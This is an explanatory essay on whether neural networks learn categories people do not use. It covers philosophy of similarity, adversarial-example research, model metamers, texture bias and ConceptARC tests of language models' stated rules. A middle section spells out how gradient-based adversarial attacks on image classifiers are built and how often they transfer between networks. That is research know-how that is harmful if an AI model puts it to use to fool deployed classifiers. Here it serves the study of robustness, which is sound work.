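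We can see how much depends on this from a very simple learner, which copies the answer of whichever training example is most similar to the new case. Suppose its examples are a red circle, labelled "yes", and a blue triangle, labelled "no". It measures the difference between two figures by adding c if their colours differ and s if their shapes differ. For a red triangle, this gives:

difference from the red circle = s

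difference from the blue triangle = c

The learner answers "yes" if c is larger than s, because the red circle is then the closer match, and "no" if s is larger. Both versions fit the training examples perfectly, and adding any number of red circles and blue triangles would change neither.

Quine explained the human sense of similarity by evolution. Animals whose sense of similarity led to good predictions were more likely to survive and pass it on. This is a plausible account of why green seems natural to us, but it doesn't show that other categories would fail. Natural selection acted only on the senses of similarity that our ancestors and their rivals happened to have, and only through tasks such as finding food, not predicting how proteins fold. It also couldn't have favoured green over grue, because until t an animal that sorted things by grue would behave exactly like one that sorted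 them by green.

Quine expected mature sciences to gradually abandon our inborn sense of similarity. Biologists, for example, group whales with cows, even though whales look more like sharks. Buckner concludes that Quine gave us a reason to start from familiar categories, but not to reject unfamiliar ones that predict better.

Early AI researchers could avoid this problem as long as programmers supplied the categories. The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that it was a philosophical problem that AI must evade rather than solve. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) discusses an early program that learned from examples what an arch is. Its programmers had given it a list of relations to use, such as "left-of" and "supported by", but a network that starts from pixels has no such list.

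### What shapes a network's sense of similarity

A network's architecture makes it treat some inputs as similar before training begins. A convolutional network, a common type of image network, slides the same small filter over every part of a picture. A filter that detects vertical edges might respond 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 at four neighbouring positions. A pooling unit then passes on only the highest response, 0.9. If the edge moves one position to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.1, but the unit still passes on 0.9, so later layers get the same signal from both pictures.

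Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) bases an account of abstraction on this mechanism. One representation is more abstract than another, relative to a set of tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that gets in the way of those tasks. This "nuisance variation" includes size, position and angle in object recognition, and pitch and duration in sound recognition.

Buckner uses this account to answer a puzzle from John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor right-angled nor any other particular kind, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a triangle. In a network, the general category is a region that contains many representations, so it does not have to look like any one triangle.

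Training moves a network's representations of a category's members into the same region. In the early layers, a cat seen from the front may be closer to a dog seen from the front than to a cat seen from behind. Each layer changes these distances, until the cats are close together and a simple boundary separates them from the dogs. The network may still keep information about nuisance variation, which is variation that doesn't affect the category, such as viewing angle. Buckner cites research that found this information easiest to read from the deepest layers.

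Which differences can be ignored depends on the task. Orientation doesn't matter for recognizing a chair, but it matters for reading digits, because an upside-down 6 is a 9. A network that learns different tasks from ours may therefore ignore differences that matter to people and respond to ones that people ignore.

The training objective can also depart from human judgement. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that some objectives penalise every mistake equally. A network then gets the same penalty for mistaking a leopard for an elephant as for mistaking it for a cheetah, though most people would think the first mistake much worse.

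The data also don't cover every case. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), discussed networks that did well on ordinary test images but failed on slightly altered ones. Carefully chosen changes, with an average size of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 left it at 51%. Other networks classified meaningless static as a lion with near certainty. Shalizi inferred that people's perceptual features are "very different" from a network's.

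He suggested that even ten million training images are far apart from one another, so training a network to do well on images like these does little to control what it does with images that fall between them. He also thought that any method with very many features might have the same weakness. If so, these failures are weaker evidence of a problem specific to neural networks.

Different origins make different categories likely, but not certain. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors, but they have similar shapes because both have to move fast through water. The origins of networks and brains are also not completely separate, since convolutional networks imitate a mechanism that neuroscientists proposed for the visual cortex of cats. Some researchers argue that well-trained networks converge on shared categories whatever their design.

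### Predicting from unfamiliar features

The claim that networks successfully use features people do not is the only step that rests directly on experiments. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) supplied the best-known evidence, by showing that image networks can learn to label ordinary photographs from features that people do not notice. Freiesleben illustrates the options with a network that has to tell sweaters from shoes:

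| Kind of feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Part of what defines the class | The shape of the object |
| A good clue that people use | Shoelaces, or the pleats of a sweater |
| A good clue that people do not use | The fine texture typical of sweaters |
| An accident of the dataset | A particular background |

A network that uses texture may still sort sweaters from shoes as people do. Similarly, a vending machine can identify coins by weight and diameter, while people look at the design, and both normally sort the coins into the same kinds. But the machine would also accept a blank metal disc of the right size and weight, and a shopkeeper would not. A network can likewise give a human category as its answer even if some of the features that lead to it are non-human categories. "Rest on" in the argument's conclusion is accurate for such a network, but it would be wrong to add that the network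 has no category of sweaters.

### Noise, real features and artefacts

Researchers first suspected that the unfamiliar features were noise, meaning chance patterns in the training examples. But at least some of these features help with new examples, which noise does not. They may be real properties of the things in the pictures, but Buckner argues that they could also be artefacts. In the published version of his paper, he defines these as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when our instruments interact with the world.

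A lens flare is an artefact. When a bright light shines into a camera, reflections inside the lens can leave a row of glowing discs across the photograph. The discs are a good guide to the light's position and strength, but there were no discs in the room, and a different lens would have produced a different pattern.

Buckner's example from mathematics is the Gibbs overshoot. A square wave jumps back and forth between −1 and 1. We can approximate it by adding up sine waves:

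f(x) = (4/π) · (sin x + (1/3) sin 3x + (1/5) sin 5x + …)

The sum rises too high just after each upward jump before it settles near 1. Adding more waves makes this error narrower, but hardly any lower:

| Number of sine waves | Highest value (should be 1) | Distance from the jump to the peak, as a share of the flat stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.18 | 10% |
| 125 | 1.18 | 0.4% |

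The overshoot shows very accurately where the jump is, but it gives the wrong height. Whether the error matters depends on the purpose. Buckner suggests that the overshoot might help someone separate the phases of a heartbeat in an electrical recording, but that using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause serious mistakes.

A network also passes its input through many mathematical steps, so its later layers may well contain useful artefacts. Buckner thinks this is likely, but he gives no proven example among the features that image classifiers use.

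Some unfamiliar features may be real, however. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three. A patch of feathers that looks dull to us may have a strong contrast for another bird, which may make a mating display attractive. The contrast comes from the feathers even though we can't see it, so our failure to recognise a feature is no evidence that it is an artefact.

For the argument about categories, real features and artefacts both count as non-human if people do not use them. The distinction matters more to scientists, because a real feature might be a natural kind that people have overlooked, while an artefact may reveal as much about the network as about the thing it classifies.

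### Finding out which is which

Buckner proposes three remedies and thinks researchers should use them together. The first is to trace where a feature comes from. For example, images produced by neural networks used to contain faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers found that the patterns came from enlarging the images in overlapping steps, and they reduced the patterns by enlarging the images differently.

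Tracing would be easier if researchers knew what kinds of feature to expect. Buckner takes up Gabriel Goh's distinction between two kinds. One is a collection of clues that are weak and fragile individually but useful and reliable together. Buckner thinks science might want to keep these. The other mixes a reliable clue with a useless one, so we could always do at least as well with the reliable clue alone.

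Another remedy is to compare methods. Sociologists rarely have a perfect way to measure something, so they measure it in several ways and trust a result more if the methods agree. Researchers can likewise train very different networks on the same data and check whether the networks learn the same feature. But it is hard to know what to vary, because two networks that differ in many ways may still share the design choice that produces an artefact.

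The remaining remedy is to intervene, by changing the pattern and seeing whether the outcome changes too. Buckner used to get migraines with visual disturbances when he cycled through a particular forest in Germany, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. While he was in Germany, the disturbances were a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but preventing them with medicine would not have changed where he was or the weather. If biologists could make proteins fold as they wanted by altering a pattern that a network had found in them, the pattern would probably be real.

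Interventions are strong evidence when they succeed but prove less when they fail. For example, a falling barometer is a real sign of an approaching storm, even though nobody can prevent the storm by moving the needle. Buckner accepts that requiring an intervention to succeed may be too strict. In the published version, he replaced this requirement with a wider set of standards, including how precise an explanation is and how well it fits existing theory.

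### Some, most or all

Charton and Narayanan's models sorted numbers by their binary endings, and this one clear case is enough to show that some of a network's abstractions rest on non-human categories. The points about limited examples and different senses of similarity help to explain why this happens, but they could both be true even if every network ended up with human categories.

There are good reasons to think a network will share some of our categories. People choose most of the labels used in training, and a network that labels chairs as people do must sort chairs from other objects in roughly the same way, whatever features it uses. People also write most of the text and take most of the photographs, usually of things they have names for. Many human categories are useful for predicting such data well.

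However, a network trained on human data can still learn categories that people don't use. Labels give the right answers only for the labelled examples, so a network trained on labelled prime numbers can learn a rule about last digits. People also record details they didn't intend to, as when someone photographs a sweater to show its shape and also captures its texture.

Networks can learn human categories that nobody labelled for them. López-Rubio's *Throwing light on black boxes* discusses image networks trained only with labels for whole scenes, such as "kitchen" or "dining room". Individual units in these networks respond to chairs, tables or trees. In related networks that generate images, researchers could add a door by activating the right units, although this often failed in the middle of the sky.

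López-Rubio concludes that such categories are intrinsic to the images and do not depend on human knowledge. That seems too strong, because people choose which scenes to photograph and define rooms by what they do in them. A dining room is a place to eat, so tables and chairs are obvious clues that a room is one. The networks still provide good evidence that some of their categories are human.

Boge describes an example from physics that involves no photographs or human labels. A network called SciNet compressed a simulated pendulum's past positions into three units, then used them to predict its motion. One unit came to match the strength of the damping, which slows the pendulum down, and another matched the spring constant in the equation of motion. The third was barely active. The researchers had not given the network either quantity, though both were in the equation that generated the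 data.

It is hard to judge whether most of a network's categories differ from ours, because nobody has a good way to count categories. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful predictive concepts that people don't use than ones they do. Even if that is right, a network may learn only a few of the unfamiliar concepts, or depend on them much less than on familiar ones.

How many of a network's categories count as non-human also depends on the definition. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, even binary endings, a mild case of a non-human category, are a human concept because mathematicians use them. A non-human concept can also become human under this definition once researchers learn to describe and use it.

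### Categories spread over many units

Freiesleben concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, but probably don't store each one in a single unit. He sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must affect the network's use of the concept.

The evidence for single units often fails these conditions. One well-known study compared the area of a picture where a unit was active with the area that people had marked as, say, an airplane. It divided the overlap by the total area that the two covered together:

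score = overlap / combined area

The study counted a unit as a match if its overlap score was above 0.04. If the two areas being compared are 100 pixels each, about 8 shared pixels are enough. Freiesleben found that even the best examples shown scored only about 0.30, which would be about 46 shared pixels. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the related class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

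Shalizi warned against reading too much into single units. People easily find a common theme even in random lists of words, so they may also find one in the pictures that happen to activate a unit. He thought a category such as "white flower" was more likely to be spread across the network. If so, a network may have a category of chairs even if researchers find no single unit for it.

Methods that look for spread-out categories are limited in a different way, because people have to supply examples of each category. One method collects pictures with and without some property, such as the colour red, and finds the direction in the network's activity that best separates them. Researchers then check whether a small move in that direction changes the network's answer. They found that an image network used red to recognise fire engines. But the method can only find categories that people already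 have, so a long list of human categories found this way is little evidence of how many non-human ones a network also uses.

### Concepts or stand-ins

Boge agrees that networks can succeed by using features that people do not recognise, but doubts that they have concepts at all. He proposes that they have "functional concept proxies", which function as concepts in one set of tasks but not in at least one task outside that set.

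One of Boge's examples is a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off the units associated with trees, fewer trees appeared, so these units functioned partly like a concept. Other units in networks of this kind produced meaningless smudges. He argues that someone with a real concept of a bedroom would not connect beds with greyish-violet smudges.

Boge makes a similar point about a network that classified simulated particle collisions. Researchers adjusted the data so that the mass of a hypothetical particle no longer provided any information. In one of their two simulations, the network then did no better than chance. It had evidently relied on information about mass, although it had received only simpler measurements. But Boge argues that it had no concept of a particle or of how one particle decays into others.

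Boge also objects to attributing "alien concepts" to networks when tiny changes to a picture alter their answers. If a wanted man got past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, we would doubt the officer's ability to recognise faces before we decided that the officer had an alien concept of a face.

This is a fair warning against treating every strange mistake as a sign of hidden insight. But a change that looks small to us can be large by another standard. Two phone numbers that differ by a single digit can belong to people in different cities. To tell whether the network's answer was arbitrary or followed a consistent category, we would need to know how it groups many other pictures. A category, meaning a way to sort inputs, also requires much less than a concept in Boge's sense. His objection therefore does not refute the "some" conclusion.

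Boge worries more about science, where a network might make excellent predictions from real patterns for which scientists have no concept. They could then use its answers without understanding them. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers often compare networks that use shortcuts to Clever Hans, and Boge is describing the opposite case. With SciNet, researchers could identify the damping and the spring constant because they already knew which quantities to compare with the network's units. For a phenomenon that nobody understands, they would not know which quantities to try.

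## What do image networks respond to that people do not?

Image networks respond to fine patterns in photographs that people do not notice, and some of these patterns are reliable signs of what a photograph shows. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Some of them work because they contain real information about the wrong class, so Boge's conclusion that a fooled network is simply bad at the task is true only of the others. Boge compared such a network to a police officer who fails to recognise a man in a little make-up.

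### How a tiny change flips an answer

Making an adversarial example is like training in reverse. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. The attacker picks a wrong class, measures the error L as if that class were correct, and moves each number x in the picture a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

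x ← x − α · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here α is the size of the step, and the sign is +1 or −1. The attacker repeats this step many times but keeps each number within a fixed limit ε of its original value. A common limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white, a change people rarely notice.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a network adds these numbers, half with a weight of +1 and half with a weight of −1. If an attacker raises every number weighted +1 by 0.03 and lowers every other number by 0.03, the total changes by 3,072 × 0.03, or about 92. If each number is instead raised or lowered at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 1.7. Real networks are more complicated, but for changes this small they often behave much like a weighted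 sum.

The wrong answers often carry over to other networks. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered pictures to make a network give a chosen wrong answer. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a limit on the change to each pixel value, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. A second network of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same wrong answer to 52.1% of the altered pictures. With a limit on the total size of the change instead, the second network's figure rose to 82.5%.

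If the errors were random faults, two networks would rarely give the same wrong answer. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares this to two hastily written programs, which are unlikely to contain the same bug. The networks' agreement suggests that both had learned something from their shared training data.

### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that what the networks share is a set of useful but fragile features. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

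usefulness = average of y · f(x)

worst-case usefulness = average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ), over all allowed changes δ

A feature is useful if the first number is above zero, because f then tends to have the same sign as the label. It is useful but non-robust if the first number is clearly positive and the second is negative, which means the feature predicts the label on natural pictures, but an allowed change can make it predict the opposite label.

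For features that are simple weighted sums, an attack lowers the usefulness by a fixed amount:

| Feature | Usefulness | Largest drop from an allowed change | Worst-case usefulness | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | robust |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | non-robust |

Under this definition, a non-robust feature can be visible to people. Thin, pale stripes on a white shirt would be non-robust if the allowed changes were as large as the contrast between the stripes and the cloth. Researchers usually set the limit so low that people do not notice the change. In those experiments, reversing a non-robust feature does not change people's answers, so people are evidently not relying on that feature.

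### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether non-robust features are really useful, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each photograph, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
3. Change the photograph very slightly, so that the network classifies it as the target class.
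4. Label the altered photograph with the target class. People still see a dog, but the label is "cat".
5. Train a new network, from scratch, on these altered photographs and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In one version they chose the target classes at random. In another they used a fixed rule, so that every photograph of a given class got the same wrong label. They tried both on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger collection:

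| Training pictures | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Correct on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible shapes will call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network got 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned from the patterns that the attack added to the pictures. Those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, because otherwise they would not have helped in the test.

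This proves that at least some of the patterns are general rather than chance details of the training photographs. They are enough, without visible features, for a network to classify many new photographs correctly. It doesn't show how much an ordinary network depends on these patterns when visible features point to the same answer.

The researchers also tried to remove the fragile features. They began with a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which a program attacks each training picture and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. For each training photograph, they then adjusted an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same activity in that network's second-to-last layer. A new network trained on the adjusted pictures, without attacks, resisted attacks fairly well. When the researchers made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new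 network was accurate but had almost no resistance. So the weakness comes at least partly from the training data.

### Objections and replications

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each reproduced the relabelling experiment.

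The attacks might have added faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the version with random targets, it classified 23.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, so the attacks had added some robust information. After training on the version with a fixed rule, it got only 6.81% right, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-rule result is the safer evidence.

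*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label its own training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained on these photographs with their wrong labels correctly labeled 49.7% of ordinary photographs. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, which the second partly recovers.

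Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that the second network learns the first one's features. For example, a half-trained network may call a horse a frog because the horse is standing on grass, and a network that learns from this mistake will connect green with frogs. Green is a useful clue because many frogs sit among leaves, but people can see a green background too. So learning from wrong labels does not by itself show that a network uses features people miss. The original experiment does show this, because the only connection between each picture and its label was a change people could not notice.

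Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. He altered pictures so that they fooled one network while ten others still answered correctly. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with these pictures, giving every photograph the label of the next class in the list:

| Method of attack | New network gives the same wrong answer | Correct on ordinary photographs after relabelled training | Answers with the next class instead |
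|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed to fool only one network | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Adversarial examples from the second kind of attack hardly ever fooled a new network, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the correct classes. It learned from the visible shapes instead, and so labeled each object as the next class. These adversarial examples are bugs specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

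The first row also qualifies the original result. With this limit on the changes, the new network followed the visible features more often than the hidden ones. When Nakkiran limited the total change instead, the network followed the hidden features more often, at 33.2% for the correct class and 27.3% for the next one. The kind of feature a network follows more often evidently depends on how the attacker alters the pictures.

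Nakkiran also objected to the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that has the same value on every natural picture and differs only on altered ones. Every data set therefore has non-robust features under this definition, so we can't learn anything about a data set from the fact that it has them.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) makes a similar point with two kinds of feature that Buckner later took up. The first kind combines many weak clues. Suppose a network has 101 independent clues that are each right 55% of the time. A majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time. But if each clue is fragile, an attacker can flip many of them at once. The second kind, a contaminated feature, mixes a robust clue, such as the colour of the sky, with a fragile one that predicts nothing. The mixture is still predictive,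 but an attacker can change it by altering the fragile clue.

Contaminated features cannot explain the relabelling result. An attack on such a feature would change only its useless part, so the sky would still go with the original class. A new network would learn to connect that sky with the wrong label and would then fail on ordinary photographs. The features the new networks learned from must therefore be both fragile and informative. Some may be in the finest detail of a picture, because other researchers in the *Distill* discussion found that a network can learn from that detail alone, even though it looks meaningless to people. Whether such features belong to the objects or are artefacts of cameras and processing is a separate question.

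### Many features in the same units

The fragility may instead come from how a network stores its features. Networks seem to represent more features than they have units by storing each feature as a pattern across many units and letting the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because only a few features are present in any one picture, so they rarely interfere much.

An attacker can make a network's features interfere with each other. Suppose the pattern for "wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with the pattern for each of 100 other features, and the network ignores any "wheel" reading below 0.4. If three of those features are fully present in an ordinary picture, they add 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the reading, which the network ignores. An attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the network responds as if there were a wheel.

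Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial examples, using small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and became easier to attack. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features.

In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could only test whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first one's activity from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoder worked better on versions of ResNet18 that had gone through adversarial training, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. Attacked pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones, averaging 351 in the last stage compared with 126.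 Nobody has a way to reduce superposition directly in a network like this, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure how much of the network's weakness to attacks superposition causes.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report that the way features overlap in their small networks determines the best attack. The attacks that a standard program found were very close to it. When a network had as many units as classes, it stored the classes without overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

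Attacks may carry over from one network to another because the networks arrange their features in almost the same way. Features that often occur together tend to be arranged so that they interfere less. If the training data contain strong patterns of this kind, different networks arrive at almost the same arrangement, and the same attack works on all of them. When features were unrelated, 5% of attacks carried over, compared with 33% when features were in related pairs and 98% when all the features were related.

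The evidence is weaker for realistic networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, to sort photographs into ten classes, and limited the number of units just before the answer. One attack that changed a network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. With two units, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. With ten units, accuracy was 89.3%, but the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

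If superposition fully explains adversarial examples, a network could have the same features as people, such as wheels, ears and fur, and still make absurd mistakes because those features interfere. An adversarial example alone is therefore poor evidence that a network uses a non-human category. The relabelling experiment is better evidence, because the new networks learned something that helped with ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain overlapping pieces of useful features, which the new networks learn from, but they did not test this.

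The two explanations also disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the pattern in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Each explanation could be right about some features.

Neither explanation has led to a complete solution. Gorton and Lewis reported in 2025 that adversarial training was still the dominant defence. It takes a lot of computing power and makes networks less accurate on ordinary pictures.

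### Pictures that match only inside the network

Adversarial examples show that networks can separate pictures that people treat as the same. Networks can also treat pictures as the same when people find them completely different. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using images they call model metamers.

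Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look identical. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look like pure yellow light. To make a metamer for a network, the researchers took a natural picture and recorded the activity it produced at one stage of the network. They then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Every later stage depends only on that activity, so the network also gave both pictures the same answer.

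If a network ignored only the differences that people ignore, such as the angle of the light, people should recognise its metamers. People sorted the pictures into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They usually recognised metamers from the early stages. For metamers from the last stages, their accuracy was close to guessing for all ten image networks in the main tests, and many of the pictures looked like noise. Five of those networks had learned from especially large collections, including vision transformers and versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions.

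The same happened with two sound networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording. The networks still identified the word correctly in metamers from their late stages, but people rarely could, because these metamers sounded like noise. Image networks trained without labels produced metamers that were just as hard to recognise, so labels were not the cause either.

A picture and its metamer produce the same state inside the network but not in human perception. For a network that follows the last-digit rule, 13 and 33 are also metamers, because it treats them as the same even though only 13 is prime.

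Other networks also often failed to recognise a network's metamers. How well people recognised a network's metamers closely matched how well other networks did. Much of what a late stage ignores is therefore peculiar to that network rather than required by the task. By contrast, many standard adversarial examples fool several networks in the same way. A metamer that only one network recognises is evidence that the network's categories differ from people's, but not that networks share a set of non-human categories.

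Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though they were still much harder to recognise than natural pictures. Resistance to attack does not seem to explain the improvement, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the most resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

Most metamers from late stages look unlike any real photograph. Training does not control how a network sorts such pictures, so two networks could agree on every natural photograph and still have different metamers. The experiment shows that the networks' categories extend far beyond people's, but it is weaker evidence about how they sort ordinary photographs. The networks date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

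### Texture and shape

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that standard image networks rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely mostly on shape. According to *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), they also retrained networks on pictures with randomised textures, which made the networks rely more on shape and cope better with degraded images.

The usual test shows a network pictures in which the two clues conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the standard score:

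shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), a standard network such as ResNet-50 chooses the texture in 70–80% of images whose shape and texture conflict. But the shape bias score counts only answers that match the shape or the texture. A network that gives 30 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 960 other answers therefore has a shape bias of 75%, though it recognises very little.

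Researchers have since found other problems with the test. The conflicting texture usually covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing it from the background raised an ordinary network's shape score about as much as retraining on randomised textures did, without any change to the network. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that people often disagree about what the textures are. Their agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

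The same study made clearer pictures, on which people scored 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Standard convolutional networks recognised 46% of these shapes and 63% of the textures. The networks did better with the textures even though people found the shapes clearer, so some of the original difference seems to remain. Researchers still dispute whether such networks favour texture, and one study is titled *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025).

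A preference for texture is weak evidence of non-human categories, because people can also recognise elephant skin and use texture when shape is no help. The networks just give texture more weight than people do. This preference does not explain the metamers either, since Feather and colleagues found that networks retrained on randomised textures had metamers that were just as hard to recognise.

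### Can people guess the network's answer?

People may share more of a network's categories than adversarial examples suggest. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people nonsense pictures that a network had labelled with high confidence as familiar objects, such as a round golden blob labelled a bagel. People guessed which of two labels the network had given each picture. When the other label was taken at random from another picture, they were right 74% of the time.

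People also picked the network's label more often than chance when the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob. With all 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people beat chance. Another group, who were simply asked what each picture was, did about as well.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these results and found much less agreement. In the test with 48 labels, someone who matched the network on 2 of 48 pictures counted as beating chance. The average person matched it on about 5 pictures, or 10%, compared with 2% for guessing. Nobody matched it on half of the pictures, and on 21 pictures people did no better than chance.

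Dujmović and colleagues then used alternatives that were harder to rule out. For a picture of a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, they offered people "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can include a shape like that. Across ten such pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time.

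People and networks therefore seem to use some of the same broad clues, such as an orange glow or a repeating grid. But the network was more than 99% confident in "volcano" out of 1,000 possible labels, so it must have been using something more specific, which most people could not identify.

The results for altered pictures are similar. When a network misread altered handwritten digits, people guessed its answer 16% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. They did much better when the change was a small patch in the corner of a photograph, guessing correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, some of those patches looked like tiny pictures of the network's wrong answer. Small changes can also slightly sway people's judgements when researchers design them with human vision in mind, but nobody had designed Zhou and Firestone's pictures that way.

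## When a language model answers correctly, is it using the concept a person would use?

A language model that answers correctly is often using the concept a person would use, but the correct answer alone is weak evidence of this. Researchers can test this more directly in language models than in image networks, because a language model can write out the rule behind its answer, define a concept and judge examples of it. In puzzle tests on models from 2025, most correct answers came with the rule the puzzle's designers had in mind, but between a fifth and just over a quarter came with a different rule.

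### Two rules for the same puzzle

In 2023, Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in the same format as ARC. Each puzzle depends on one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids, making 480 tests in all. The designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people.

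In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave these tests to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to return a finished grid and a rule in ordinary English. The researchers graded a rule as intended if it used the designers' concept, unintended if it fitted all the example grids in some other way, and wrong if it did not fit them. They also graded human-written rules for the same puzzles this way.

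In one puzzle, the examples show several shapes, and the top and bottom ones disappear. One person's rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The colour numbers were only a way to encode the grids, which the models received as tables of digits, with each colour given a digit from 0 to 9.

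A made-up version with three shapes in a column shows how both rules can fit the examples:

| Grid | Top shape | Middle shape | Bottom shape | Person's rule keeps | Gemini's rule keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 cells, colour 3 | 6 cells, colour 1 | 4 cells, colour 8 | middle | middle |
| Example 2 | 4 cells, colour 2 | 4 cells, colour 7 | 4 cells, colour 5 | middle | middle |
| Test | 5 cells, colour 4 | 3 cells, colour 6 | 9 cells, colour 2 | middle | bottom |

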